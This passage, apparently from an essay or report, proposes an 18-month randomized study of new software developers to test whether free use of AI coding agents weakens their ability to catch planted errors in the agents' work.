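None of these experiments followed people at work for long enough to show whether habitual use makes them worse at checking. Shen and Tamkin want studies of new employees in real companies, and Liu and colleagues want tests over many sessions. De Jong notes that researchers have begun to track how trust and reliance change over time, but that those studies don't measure whether people can still reason independently.

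A group of software companies could run the missing study by randomly assigning newly hired developers to three groups for 18 months. The first would use agents freely. The second would use a mode that explains unfamiliar code and asks questions about it. The third would use agents freely but do one task in ten without them. Ideally, a fourth group would start without agents and receive them later, as the waiting classes did in Li's trial, though few companies may agree to that. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups would require about 175 people in each, before allowing for those who leave.

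Every three months, all the developers would debug unfamiliar code without AI and review agents' work that contained planted errors. They would also attempt a hard problem, with a bonus for a right answer to discourage them from giving up. The researchers should run the same tests on experienced developers, because testing new employees can show whether people fail to learn skills but not whether they lose skills they already had.

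The main result should be the share of planted errors that developers catch, along with how often they reject sound work. If developers who use agents freely do worse on unassisted tests but catch just as many errors, they have lost a skill that they didn't need for checking. If they also catch fewer errors as the months pass, using agents freely is saving the companies time but eroding their ability to supervise the agents.
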